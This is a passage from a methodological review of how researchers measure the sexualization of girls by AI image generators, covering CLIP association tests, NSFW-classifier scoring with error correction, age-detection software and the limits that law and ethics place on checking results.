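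The profession experiment has a different weakness, which comes from the subtraction in the association score. CLIP may place female executives unusually close to the sexual phrases, which is sexualization, or unusually far from "executive" because most pictures with that caption show men. The second is a stereotype about jobs, and it could produce a large d even if women and men were equally close to the sexual phrases. Comparing the two sexes on the sexual phrases alone would separate these explanations, and any adaptation of the test for children should report that comparison next to d.

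### Words, backgrounds and small samples

With 20 photographs per group, the standard error of d is about 0.3, so an effect of 0.49 for science in one model was not significant (p = 0.07). Chance can't explain the overall pattern, though. Wolfe and colleagues ran 81 tests, counting both intensities of each emotion, and 44 gave a significant effect in the direction they predicted, compared with about four expected by chance.

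That count makes the evidence look broader than it is, because every model was tested on the same photographs and eight of the models learned from the same data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models. The training dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, while architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. On that evidence, the nine models are closer to two independent cases than to nine. Models that share a dataset are not interchangeable, however, since the eight OpenAI models range from 0.26 to 1.26 on anger.

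The choice of words can also change the result. When Ghate and colleagues replaced the standard attribute words and pictures with ones that people had rated for pleasantness, the variance of the effect sizes fell by about 5% overall and by 34% in the tests that used only text. Wolfe and colleagues argue that using 30 prompts makes each concept more representative. Those prompts combine six phrases with five templates, so they protect against an odd template better than against an odd choice of phrase. A tester could drop one phrase at a time and check whether the effect remains.

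Photographs of the groups being compared also differ in clothing, objects and backgrounds. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guess whether a photograph showed a woman or a man from a single kind of clue. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were 71% to 81% accurate across four collections, and those given the picture with the person blacked out were 58% to 66% accurate. The researchers then altered the clues and measured gender bias again, based on whom an encoder retrieved for neutral phrases. Masking a tenth of the objects changed the score of CLIP ViT-B/32 by an average of 16.6%, and some alterations changed the scores of CLIP models by as much as 43%.

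The emotion experiment largely avoids this problem, since the same women pose in the same way and only their clothing changes. The problem remains in the profession experiment, because search results for female and male doctors may differ in pose, setting and dress. It would be worse with photographs of children if the girls wore swimsuits or dance costumes more often than the boys. The encoder might then respond to the costume, and the test would partly measure how the tester collected the photographs. Hirota and colleagues think a benchmark without such clues is practically impossible, and recommend publishing each bias score with how much it changes when the clues change. For photographs of children, that could mean reporting d for the whole picture, for the picture with its background blurred and for the face alone.

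### Extending the test to age

A test of age could use text alone, so nobody would generate or view a picture. X would contain neutral phrases that name girls, Y the same phrases about boys, A sexual descriptions, and B non-sexual ones. This test would also match how Stable Diffusion works, since it uses only CLIP's text encoder.

To follow the association from one age to the next, a tester could use the single-category version of the test. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, define it for one target w as

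d(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

Each phrase then has its own effect size. The tester computes it for girls and for boys at every age from early childhood to middle age and plots two curves. The gap between them shows the ages at which any sexual association with girls begins and ends. The test includes adults because a raised value at 15 means little without the value at 35 for comparison.

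The other version would use ordinary photographs of clothed children as targets and keep the sexual descriptions as text. Testers would then be computing sexual association scores for real children, and parents might reasonably refuse to allow this even if no individual child's score is published. Testers would need consent for that specific use and would have good reason to try the text version before asking for it.

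The text and image tests can't replace each other, because CLIP's two encoders often give conflicting results. Ghate and colleagues compared associations with young and old people in their study of 131 models, although they measured pleasantness, not sexual content. The models placed young people closer to pleasant things in text, but placed old people closer in images. The researchers suggest that the names they used to represent older people may be rare in the training captions, and that photographs carry richer information about age. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports a similar mismatch for gender and science, where the effect was large and negative in the text encoder but small, positive and not significant in the image encoder. Finding no bias with children's photographs would therefore be weak evidence about what the word "girl" does in a prompt.

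Wolfe and colleagues suspected that the ages 16 and 17 have sexual connotations in CLIP, because one generator's rate of sexualized output fell between 17 and 18. They left the question to later work. Web captions are a likely source of such connotations, since pornographic sites often call adult performers "girls" or "teens". The encoder could have learned a sexual meaning for these words from pictures of adults. In that case, the text test would show a strong association and the photograph test might show none.

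This would change the explanation more than the practical concern. A sexual meaning that "teen" picked up from adult pornography could still affect a request for a picture of a schoolgirl, because a generator receives the words without their history. An association test can't determine whether the generator would respond with a sexualized child or a sexualized adult.

A tester should also confirm that the encoder distinguishes ages, by matching age phrases to photographs of people of known age. If the embeddings for 12 and 16 are nearly identical, a flat curve shows only that the encoder is insensitive to numbers. A test with an expected answer would also help. In the study of 131 models, flowers lay closer to pleasant things than insects did, with an average d above 1 whether the researchers used text, images or both. A setup that can't reproduce an association this strong is unlikely to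 detect a weaker one.

### Does encoder bias reach the pictures?

Wolfe and colleagues argue that a consistent difference in cosines, which d measures, should also affect what a program built on CLIP does. This is convincing for programs that use the cosines directly. In *Biases Propagate*, Ghate and colleagues compared association scores with the pictures and phrases that three encoders retrieved for six groups defined by race and gender. The average rank correlation between the scores and the retrieval results was 0.83 over 114 analyses.

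Some of that correlation is built in, because retrieval ranks items by the same cosines that the association score averages. Ghate and colleagues argue that the relationship is not trivial, since its strength varied between groups and was weaker for groups underrepresented in training data. Still, retrieval differs from image generation, where another network turns the embedding into an image. The researchers also cite earlier work in which the link was weak after developers fine-tuned a model for a specific task.

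Studies of language software give more reason for caution. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, note that the word version of the test began as a way to reproduce results from human psychology, and that researchers came to use it to predict harm through a "somewhat muddy logical journey". They made word embeddings more or less biased, used each version to build programs that either worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech, and measured how unequally the programs treated different groups. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, they found a moderately high correlation between the test's scores and unequal treatment under a handful of conditions, and no correlation or a negative one under most.

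Part of the explanation is that the test and the programs were measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association tests built from the words in the programs' own test data. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure that had correlated strongly with a program's bias showed almost no correlation when computed on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). The choice of measure also matters. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several measures with gender bias in five language models that predicted people's occupations, and one variant of the association test tracked that bias much better than a popular benchmark of stereotyped sentences did. The problem extends beyond early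 language models. A review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still warns that a bias score can change while a model's behavior stays the same.

An association test for an image generator should use the neutral prompts that the generator will receive, and its sexual descriptions should be close to what a judge would count as sexualized. Even a well-matched test can give false reassurance. In the reanalysis of the pronoun programs, an association score of zero still corresponded to an accuracy gap of about 0.1, measured by F1 score.

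Studies of image generators provide better evidence for a link, though nearly all of it concerns gender and occupation. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) wrote prompts in sets of three that differed only in whether they mentioned a person, a woman or a man. They compared the results after the text encoder, after denoising, and in the finished image. At each stage, the "person" version was closer to the "man" version than to the "woman" version. They conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding and persists through the later stages.

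Their figures support this for the direction of the bias but not its size. The table gives average cosine similarities for one set of prompts.

| Generator | Text: person–woman | Text: person–man | After denoising: person–woman | After denoising: person–man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

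Versions 2.0 and 2.1 use a different text encoder from version 1.4, and their gap at the text stage is about a tenth as large (0.002 against 0.022). After denoising, the gaps are almost the same in all three versions. Cosines from different encoders are not strictly comparable, but the text-stage gaps would have led a tester to expect a much bigger difference in the output.

*LightFair* (2025) found a clearer relationship within a single type of generator. The researchers generated 500 pictures for each of 80 occupations with Stable Diffusion. The more an occupation's text embedding leaned towards pictures of one sex, the more the generated pictures favored that sex. When the researchers adjusted the text encoder to even out the embeddings' distances from pictures of each sex, the generated pictures became more balanced, which is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation. In a check on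 six occupations, the image-making network amplified the bias it received. Their measure of the encoder compares its text embeddings with pictures from the generator, so a tester who wants to avoid generating anything cannot use it.

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, offer a mathematical reason to expect a link. Take a plain prompt b, such as "nurse", and the same prompt with an attribute added, a + b, such as "woman nurse". Write e for the embedding, T for the length of the denoising process, and L for a limit on how sharply the network's output can change when the embedding changes. They prove that if

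|e(b) − e(a + b)| ≤ ε / (L√T)

then the probability of any given kind of picture differs by at most ε between the two prompts. With ε = 0.05, if "woman nurse" always produces women, "nurse" must do so at least 95% of the time. The same would hold for a neutral prompt whose embedding almost coincided with that of a sexual prompt. This bound works with the distance between two prompts and not with d, and a tester would need to know L to use it. Kuchlous and colleagues themselves describe the closeness it demands as an extremely strong requirement.

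The experiments by Kuchlous and colleagues are weaker than the theorem. Across 146 professions, gender bias in the encoder correlated only mildly with gender bias in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers used a CLIP model to sort the pictures by gender, so bias in CLIP could have affected both measurements. They also trained a small generator from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, using word embeddings that placed "nurse" nearer to "woman" and "philosopher" nearer to "man". Of 109 pictures of nurses, 59.6% showed women, and of 130 pictures of philosophers, 55.4% showed men. The researchers say this confirms that biased embeddings alone can bias the output. The figure for nurses is about two standard errors from an even split, but the one for philosophers is only 1.2 away, which chance could easily produce.

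The evidence for sexualization is thinner and comes from two generators that Wolfe and colleagues found to sexualize girls more often than boys. Both use encoders from their association tests. VQGAN-CLIP, which had the higher peak rate, uses ViT-B/32, where partial undress had a strong effect for anger and sadness. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses ViT-L/14, where those effects were small and not significant, and the effect for happiness was in the opposite direction. A tester who ran only the emotion test might have cleared Stable Diffusion. The profession test would have given more reason for suspicion, with a d of 1.11 for medicine, but it showed no effect for science.

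Comparing two generators that differ in almost every other respect can't establish whether either test predicts sexualized output. The tests also don't closely match how Stable Diffusion processes a prompt. Both experiments compared text with photographs, so they relied on CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion does not use to read a prompt. Stable Diffusion also receives a separate embedding for each fragment of the prompt, while the association test uses a single embedding for the whole text. The image-making network learns from its own training pictures, so it could sexualize girls even if the text encoder were neutral.

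A strong association in a text encoder is therefore a good reason to investigate a generator that uses it, and suggests that developers might be able to repair the encoder. Generators whose encoders show only a weak association are still worth investigating. To establish how well the test predicts sexualized pictures of girls, researchers would need to know how often many different generators produce them, which the law makes hard to measure.

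### Which encoder a generator uses

Image generators use different text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, while versions 2.0 and 2.1 use OpenCLIP's larger ViT-H. FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator from Black Forest Labs, uses both CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5, a language model that Google trained only on text.

*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce bias in FLUX, argues that CLIP supplies the overall meaning of a prompt and T5 its finer structure. Its method changes the gender or race of the people in the pictures by altering only the CLIP embedding. If the paper is right about these roles, a sexual association in CLIP could still affect FLUX's output. T5 could also contribute, because it may have learned its own associations from web text. T5 has no image encoder, so a tester could examine it only with the text version of the test.

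Results from one CLIP model may not carry over to another trained on different data. Ghate and colleagues found that datasets filtered to improve a model's accuracy tended to produce more bias, at least on tests of pleasantness. Dataset size may matter for subtler associations. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues studied 43 CLIP models in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* and found that human-like impressions of traits no photograph can show, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerged only in models trained on the largest dataset. An impression of someone's sexuality is not the same as sexualization, but the result is a reason not to test a small, convenient encoder in place of the one a generator uses. Outsiders can't run the relevant test if a company does not disclose its encoder.

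## Scoring generated images with a classifier and not looking at them

Association tests examine only the encoder, so they can't show what the rest of the generator does with a biased embedding. Unseen scoring tests the whole generator. A researcher gives it neutral prompts, runs each image through an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, which labels it as sexual or not, and records only the labels. The share of flagged images may differ from the true rate of sexualized output because the classifier makes mistakes and nobody looks at the images to check its labels.

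### The experiment on two generators from 2022

Wolfe and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They used neutral prompts for girls and boys at every age from 12 to 18, and each generator made 100 pictures for each age and sex. This produced 2,800 pictures, including 2,400 from prompts that named a minor. They started at 12 because earlier research had found self-objectification in girls of about that age, and they expected sexualized output to increase during the teenage years.

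Wolfe and colleagues used a small neural network from an open-source library maintained by Gant Laborde as their classifier. It sorts pictures into five categories: pornographic, "sexy", neutral, hentai (pornographic artwork) and other drawings. They counted a picture as sexualized if the classifier put it in the pornographic, sexy or hentai category.

The share of VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of girls that the classifier flagged rose with age to 73% at 17, then fell to 47% at 18. For Stable Diffusion, the share peaked at 42% and showed no trend with age. The share for boys never exceeded 9% with either generator. One version of the abstract, still online, gives 73% as the maximum for both generators, but the final paper gives 42% for Stable Diffusion.

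Chance can't explain the difference between the sexes. Even the smaller difference, 42% against 9%, is almost six standard errors with 100 pictures in each group. The remaining doubts are about the classifier and what was in the pictures.

Wolfe and colleagues did not look at any image generated from a prompt that specified an age under 18. The paper doesn't say whether they deleted those images. They withheld any code that could generate pornographic images of minors, and said they would release only code and data without sensitive content.

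### Checking the classifier against people at 18

To test the classifier, two of the researchers each labelled the 200 pictures that VQGAN-CLIP had made for age 18, half female and half male, as sexualized or not. They did this before seeing the classifier's results.

| Judge | Female pictures called sexualized | Male pictures called sexualized | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 47% | 3% | 15.7 | 44 points |
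| First rater | 75% | 9% | 8.3 | 66 points |
| Second rater | 88% | 12% | 7.3 | 76 points |

The classifier flagged fewer pictures than either rater, perhaps partly because the raters applied a wider standard. The library's description of "sexy" requires a picture to be sexually explicit, whereas the raters also counted suggestive poses, scenes with sexual connotations, and bodies framed to leave out the face. That last criterion probably mattered, because many of the female pictures had no face or head.

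The classifier appears to exaggerate the bias if only the ratio is reported, and to understate it if only the gap is. The ratio is less reliable here because its denominator is three pictures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 49, which easily includes both raters' figures.

Wolfe and colleagues summarize agreement with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently different judges rate the same items. Alpha was 0.86 for the classifier and both raters together, 0.79 for the classifier and the first rater, and 0.73 for the classifier and the second. These values are respectable, but alpha mostly reflects whether judges rank items alike, so it can be high even when a classifier flags half as many pictures as a person does.

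The alphas do contain some useful information that the paper doesn't spell out. Suppose one judge flags a share u of the pictures, another flags a share v, and both flag a share w. Then

alpha = 4(w − uv) / [u(1 − u) + v(1 − v) + 2(w − uv)]

Over all 200 pictures, the first rater flagged 42% and the classifier flagged 25%, or 50 pictures. For alpha to be 0.79, the share flagged by both (w) must be about 0.246, or 49 pictures. The same calculation for the second rater gives 50. If the researchers computed alpha over all 200 pictures together, which fits the figures, then the raters agreed with nearly every flag the classifier raised, and its mistakes at 18 were almost all misses.

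This suggests that the classifier raises few false alarms, but it isn't conclusive. The first rater judged only 25 of the female pictures innocent, and the second only 12. With so few, the classifier could wrongly flag as many as a fifth of innocent female pictures and still have made no more than one mistake here. The raters were also members of the research team, and could presumably see whether a picture was meant to show a woman or a man. Outside raters who did not know the hypothesis would have made the check stronger.

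### The standard correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They describe the test by two numbers. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of true cases that it catches, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of non-cases that it correctly passes. If p is the true share of sexualized pictures, the classifier will on average flag a share

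q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 60% of sexualized pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 30 out of 100 pictures of girls, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 45%. The correction also magnifies the sampling error. The flagged share has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.55 raises that to 8.3, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 62%. This range assumes that the classifier's error rates are known exactly.

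If the same classifier flags 3 pictures of boys out of 100, the formula gives a rate of −4%. A negative rate is impossible, so either the classifier happened to raise fewer false alarms than expected, or its false-alarm rate for boys is not 5%. A researcher who reports zero would hide this warning sign.

If the classifier makes errors at the same rates for both sexes, the formula gives a measured gap equal to the true gap multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1), so any imperfect classifier shrinks it. False alarms pull the ratio towards 1, and misses leave it unchanged. Equal error rates therefore can't make either measure too large, provided the classifier is better than chance. The classifier's ratio at 18 was about twice the raters', so either its error rates differed between the sexes or it flagged only three male pictures by chance. It caught at most 47 of the 75 to 88 female pictures that the raters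 called sexualized (53% to 63%), but at most 3 of the 9 to 12 male ones (25% to 33%). The male numbers are too small to show which explanation is right.

### Why the errors at 18 can't explain the rate at 17

Using the error rates from age 18 to correct the figures for younger ages gives an impossible result for VQGAN-CLIP at age 17.

q is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. If the classifier is better than chance, its sensitivity is the larger of the two, so the share it flags can't be expected to exceed its sensitivity, even when every picture is sexualized. By the first rater's standard, 75 female pictures at 18 were sexualized, and the classifier flagged only 47 pictures in all, so its sensitivity was at most 47/75, or 63%. Yet it flagged 73% at 17. If false alarms were as rare at 17 as they seem to have been at 18, the corrected rate would be about 116%.

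A classifier with constant error rates could produce the difference between 73% and 63% by chance, because the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 7. By the second rater's standard, the sensitivity was at most 47/88, or 53%, and the difference is 20 points, or 2.8 standard errors. The argument is therefore only suggestive by the first rater's standard but fairly strong by the second's.

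The comparison favors the assumption of constant error rates because it treats every picture at 17 as sexualized, and any lower true rate would widen the discrepancy. But 17 stands out because it had the highest rate of all the ages tested, and the highest of several noisy figures tends to be partly luck. Correcting for the choice of 17 from six ages under 18 would weaken the result for the second rater but not remove it.

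If the classifier did behave differently at 17, the pictures may have been more explicit and so easier to catch, in which case the share of sexualized pictures at 17 could have been the same as at 18 or even lower. Or the classifier may have raised more false alarms over younger-looking bodies. The labels can't separate these possibilities because nobody looked at the pictures. The whole curve from 12 to 18 has the same problem, since a rise in flags with age could come from the generator, the classifier or both.

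Wolfe and colleagues point out that the raters' figures for age 18 are consistent with the classifier's figure for age 17. This is weak evidence that sexualization held steady between those ages, because the figures for 18 come from people's judgments and the figure for 17 comes from a more conservative classifier.

The check covered only VQGAN-CLIP, whose pictures often had cartoonish or distorted faces and backgrounds. There is no reason to think the classifier makes the same errors on another generator's pictures. If its sensitivity were the same for Stable Diffusion, that generator's 42% would correspond to a true rate of 67% to 79%.

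### False alarms by sex, age and skin tone

The experiment would be much less informative if NSFW classifiers tended to flag innocent pictures of girls. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers on ordinary photographs. They treated all the photographs as safe, so every flag counted as a false alarm. One classifier is a larger network with the same five categories as the classifier in the 2022 experiment. Another, CLIP-classifier, is a network trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The third, CLIP-distance, is the safety checker built into Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compares a picture's embedding with 17 undisclosed sexual concepts. The table gives the percentage of safe web photographs each one flagged.

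| Classifier | Women | Men | Age 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-category network | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

All three classifiers flagged women more often than men. They did so on a second collection of photographs too, although the difference there was negligible for the safety checker. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The safety checker also flagged sausages and doughnuts. When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture had influenced the classifiers, women's faces were prominent. In one photograph, CLIP-classifier responded to a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing far more skin.

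Two of the classifiers had their highest false-alarm rates on photographs of children. Many of the flagged photographs of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes, which suggests that the classifiers respond to bare skin. CLIP-classifier had its highest rate on photographs of 15-to-29-year-olds. These age bands don't match the 12-to-18 range well, and Leu and colleagues did not break the results down by age and sex together, so they give no false-alarm rate for girls.

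All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often. CLIP-classifier, for example, flagged 8.4% of them and 1.9% of the others. The researchers urge caution because the web photographs showed about eight times as many lighter-skinned people as others. If the pattern is real, a researcher using these classifiers to compare images of Black and White girls would tend to overstate the sexualization of White girls and could miss a bias against Black girls.

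The low rates for the five-category network don't show that the classifier Wolfe and colleagues used was reliable, because Leu and colleagues counted a flag only when the network's score for pornography exceeded 0.7. Wolfe and colleagues also counted "sexy" pictures, a category much closer to ordinary clothing. *Large image datasets* (2020) used a network of the same type as Wolfe and colleagues', with the same five categories, on the photographs in ImageNet, a standard training collection. The network's combined score for the pornographic, sexy and hentai categories averaged 0.859 out of 1 for photographs labelled "bikini". The collection included some voyeuristic beach pictures, but such a high average suggests that swimwear alone can trigger the classifier. If so, a generator that often put girls in swimsuits and boys in jackets would appear to sexualize girls, whether or not a careful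 viewer would agree.

Artistic style also makes images harder to classify. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes and found that their performance varied with both gender and artistic style. Further training did not fully solve the problem of telling art from pornography. Generated images can be harder still because they often mix cartoonish and photographic features, as *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes. A classifier trained on clear examples of each may be unreliable on the mixture.

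### What false alarms alone can establish

Researchers can lawfully measure false alarms on children by using ordinary photographs of clothed children, with consent. Measuring misses the same way would require a collection of sexualized pictures of children, so they can't do it. Leu and colleagues chose not to measure misses even for adults, citing a lack of reliable collections and ethical concerns about downloading and keeping sexual images. A researcher may therefore know the false-alarm rate f but nothing about sensitivity.

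That is still enough to set a minimum. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so the true rate must be at least

(q − f) / (1 − f)

If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of innocent pictures of girls, Stable Diffusion's 42% would imply a true rate of at least 36%, ignoring sampling error. The classifier would have to wrongly flag 36% of innocent pictures of girls to bring that minimum down to 9%, the share flagged for boys. For VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of 17-year-old girls, it would have to wrongly flag 70%. The highest false-alarm rate for women in the audit was 18.5%, from a different kind of classifier. False alarms at the rates found so far therefore don't account for the result, although nobody has measured them on generated pictures of girls.

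Skeptics have a stronger case when it comes to images the classifier missed. It may overlook sexualized boys, which would make the measured rate for boys too low. If it caught only a quarter of them, as the second rater's labels at age 18 would imply, a flagged share of 9% would correspond to a true rate of 36%, close to the share flagged for girls with Stable Diffusion. For VQGAN-CLIP at age 18, the raters resolved this doubt by looking at the images and finding a large difference between the sexes, but nobody made the same check for Stable Diffusion.

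### Pictures the generator blanks

Stable Diffusion's safety checker replaces any picture it flags with a black image, so the researcher's own classifier never receives the original. This raises or lowers the measured rate, depending on how the researcher counts the black images.

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures, its filter blanks 30, and the researcher's classifier flags 20 of the remaining 70. The rate is 20% if blanks count as not sexualized, 50% if they count as sexualized, and 29% (20 out of 70) if the researcher discards them. The 20% figure describes what users receive, provided the classifier is right. The 50% figure is closer to what the network produced, but only if the filter is accurate. The 29% figure is hard to interpret because the filter has removed pictures based on the same quality the researcher is trying to measure.

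The filter's errors can also distort the results. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5's version of the safety checker flagged 9.1% of safe photographs of children, more than twice its rate for adults aged 30 to 64. Counting every blank as sexualized would therefore tend to exaggerate the problem for younger ages, while counting none would miss the sexualized images the filter correctly blocked.

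Wolfe and colleagues mention the black images and say they provide the results "filtered by Stable Diffusion and the CNN" (their classifier). They do not make clear how they counted blank images in the percentages, so readers can't tell how much of the 42% came from Stable Diffusion and how much from the CNN, or whether the figure describes the image-generating network or the finished product. Reporting three counts (blanked, flagged and neither) would let readers calculate the rate either way.

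### Whether the pictures show children

A prompt for a 14-year-old may produce a child, an adult, or no recognizable person. If nobody looks at the images, the researcher must either assume that each one matches its prompt or use another program to judge whether it shows a child.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, compared more than 20 automated methods of finding pictures of anyone under 18, including drawings and pictures that show only part of a body. Some methods estimated age from a face. Others used a language model to check the caption, matched the caption against lists of words that refer to children, or used a model that accepts images to answer a question about the picture. The researchers tested the methods on two hand-labelled collections: about 10,000 pictures from CC3M, a set of captioned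 web images, and about 2,000 from LAION-Face, a set of web pictures with faces. The table shows the most sensitive method that used only the picture and the most sensitive one that also used its caption.

| Collection | Evidence used | Child pictures found | Other pictures wrongly flagged | Flagged pictures that showed a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
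| CC3M | Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture and caption | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |
| LAION-Face | Picture only | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |

The method that found the most children missed 6% of them and wrongly flagged more than a third of the other pictures. Creţu and colleagues were studying how to remove children from training data, where a missed child may matter more than a false alarm, but both errors are equally damaging when measuring sexualization.

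Captions would help even less in scoring unseen images than these figures suggest. A generated picture's only caption is its prompt, and a neutral prompt for a girl already names a child, so a program that matches words would report a child every time, whatever the picture showed. The picture-only rows are the relevant ones, but their error rates can still make the result unreliable. If a generator produced 100 sexualized pictures, 10 of children and 90 of adults, a detector with the picture-only error rates for CC3M would find about 9 of the children and wrongly add about 10 of the adults, so more than half of the pictures it reported as sexualized children would show adults.

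The software could perform worse on generated pictures than it did on the benchmark, which used ordinary web pictures. If many of VQGAN-CLIP's pictures had no face, as was the case at 18, most would be poor material for software that estimates age from faces. The benchmark also tested only whether a person is under 18, so it doesn't support estimates of a specific age, such as 13 or 16. Only a few authorized bodies can test whether these programs make more mistakes on sexualized pictures, for instance by treating makeup or adult clothing as signs of age.

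Software can misjudge sex as well. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran three face-analysis programs on neutral portraits of adults made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. InsightFace identified the intended sex for 90% of Black men but only 39.5% of Black women. DeepFace was right for 99.5% of the men and 32.5% of the women, and FairFace for 100% and 95.5%. A researcher who grouped pictures by the sex that DeepFace assigned would count most of the Black women as men. Grouping them by prompt avoids this error but assumes that the images match their prompts.

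### Newer generators

There seems to be no published replication using prompts describing minors on a current generator. The nearest study is again *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, which applied Laborde's detector to pictures of adult women and men from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. The researchers had noticed that both versions showed women with bare shoulders, low necklines and cleavage more often than men, whatever characteristic the prompt described. To see whether the detector's labels matched that impression, they compared label rates by sex and race. They warned that such detectors may flag women too readily, and the appendix on this analysis reports no human check of the labels.

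The rates from 2022 may not describe later models. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on requests with sexual content. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 kept producing sexual pictures even when the request also asked for clothing, while the later SDXL consistently produced safe ones. This shows how much sexual output can change between versions, but the study tested deliberate requests, so it is weak evidence about neutral prompts. For neutral prompts, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* found that raters gave pictures of women unusually low scores for sexual content. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* studied pictures of girls from later generators, but used human raters rather than a classifier to score them.

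A newer base model doesn't guarantee less bias, because developers often adjust generators after initial training. Many use a reward model, a program that scores how good a picture is or how much people would like it, and then change the generator or its output to raise the score. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects pictures of people. They prompted three fast open generators with a person's race and sex and an everyday activity, and scored each picture before and after optimizing it. With the reward model that had the strongest effect, the share of pictures flagged by an NSFW classifier rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

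Their design addresses two of the problems in the 2022 experiment. Comparing each picture with its own earlier version cancels out classifier errors that occur in both, such as a false alarm triggered by a woman's face. Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured how much of the visible person is bare skin on the body, which requires no judgment about what is sexual. That share rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones, compared with 2.7 times for the classifier's labels. The two measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone. The evidence is still incomplete because people can be sexualized while clothed, and bare skin can be innocent.

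A researcher could adapt both ideas to score images without looking at them. Using two classifiers trained on different data, along with a measure of bare skin, would show whether the difference between girls and boys depends on which program scores the images. But if all these measures shared a bias, their agreement would be misleading. That is a real possibility, since all three classifiers in the 2024 audit flagged women more often than men.

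### What the labels support, and who can check them

The labels from the 2022 experiment are more reliable for comparing girls with boys than for estimating how often images were sexualized. They are good evidence that VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion produced different images from neutral prompts for girls and for boys, and that a sexual-content classifier detected part of the difference. For VQGAN-CLIP, the human check of images for 18-year-olds makes sexualization the most likely explanation. The claim that 73% of the pictures for 17-year-old girls were sexualized is much less secure, because that figure is hard to reconcile with the only error rates that were measured.

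Wolfe and colleagues' headline percentages also combine pornographic pictures with merely "sexy" ones, so they don't show how severe the pictures are or how many a court might consider illegal. Publishing the classifier's five categories separately would help, though none of them corresponds to what the law prohibits.

A reader who distrusts the labels can't ask for the pictures and relabel them, as in most research, because sharing them would mean distributing what may be illegal images of children. The pictures can be relabeled only if the researchers kept them, and then only by someone with legal authority to view such material. Repeating the experiment would carry the same legal risk as the original, and because the code was withheld, even a group with permission would find it difficult to repeat exactly.

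Researchers can still make some later checks possible if they plan for them. They can save all the classifier's scores for every picture, so that others can try a stricter threshold or leave out the "sexy" category. They can record which pictures the generator blanked, the exact version of the classifier, and the output of any second classifier. They can also repeat the human check on pictures of adults of several ages from every generator in the study, to see how much the error rates vary. None of this would let a later researcher correct a mistake that all the programs made, or use the pictures to answer a new question. Nobody could run a better classifier on the pictures after they are deleted, so researchers have to choose any program they might need before then.

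## Human ratings of age and clothing in non-sexual images

Researchers can't find a classifier's mistakes if nobody looks at the images. Another design avoids this problem by having people rate ordinary pictures of children. The researcher asks the generator for everyday scenes, screens the results, and asks raters how old each child looks, how revealing her clothes are and how she is posed. The researcher then compares the average ratings between two groups, such as Black girls and White girls.

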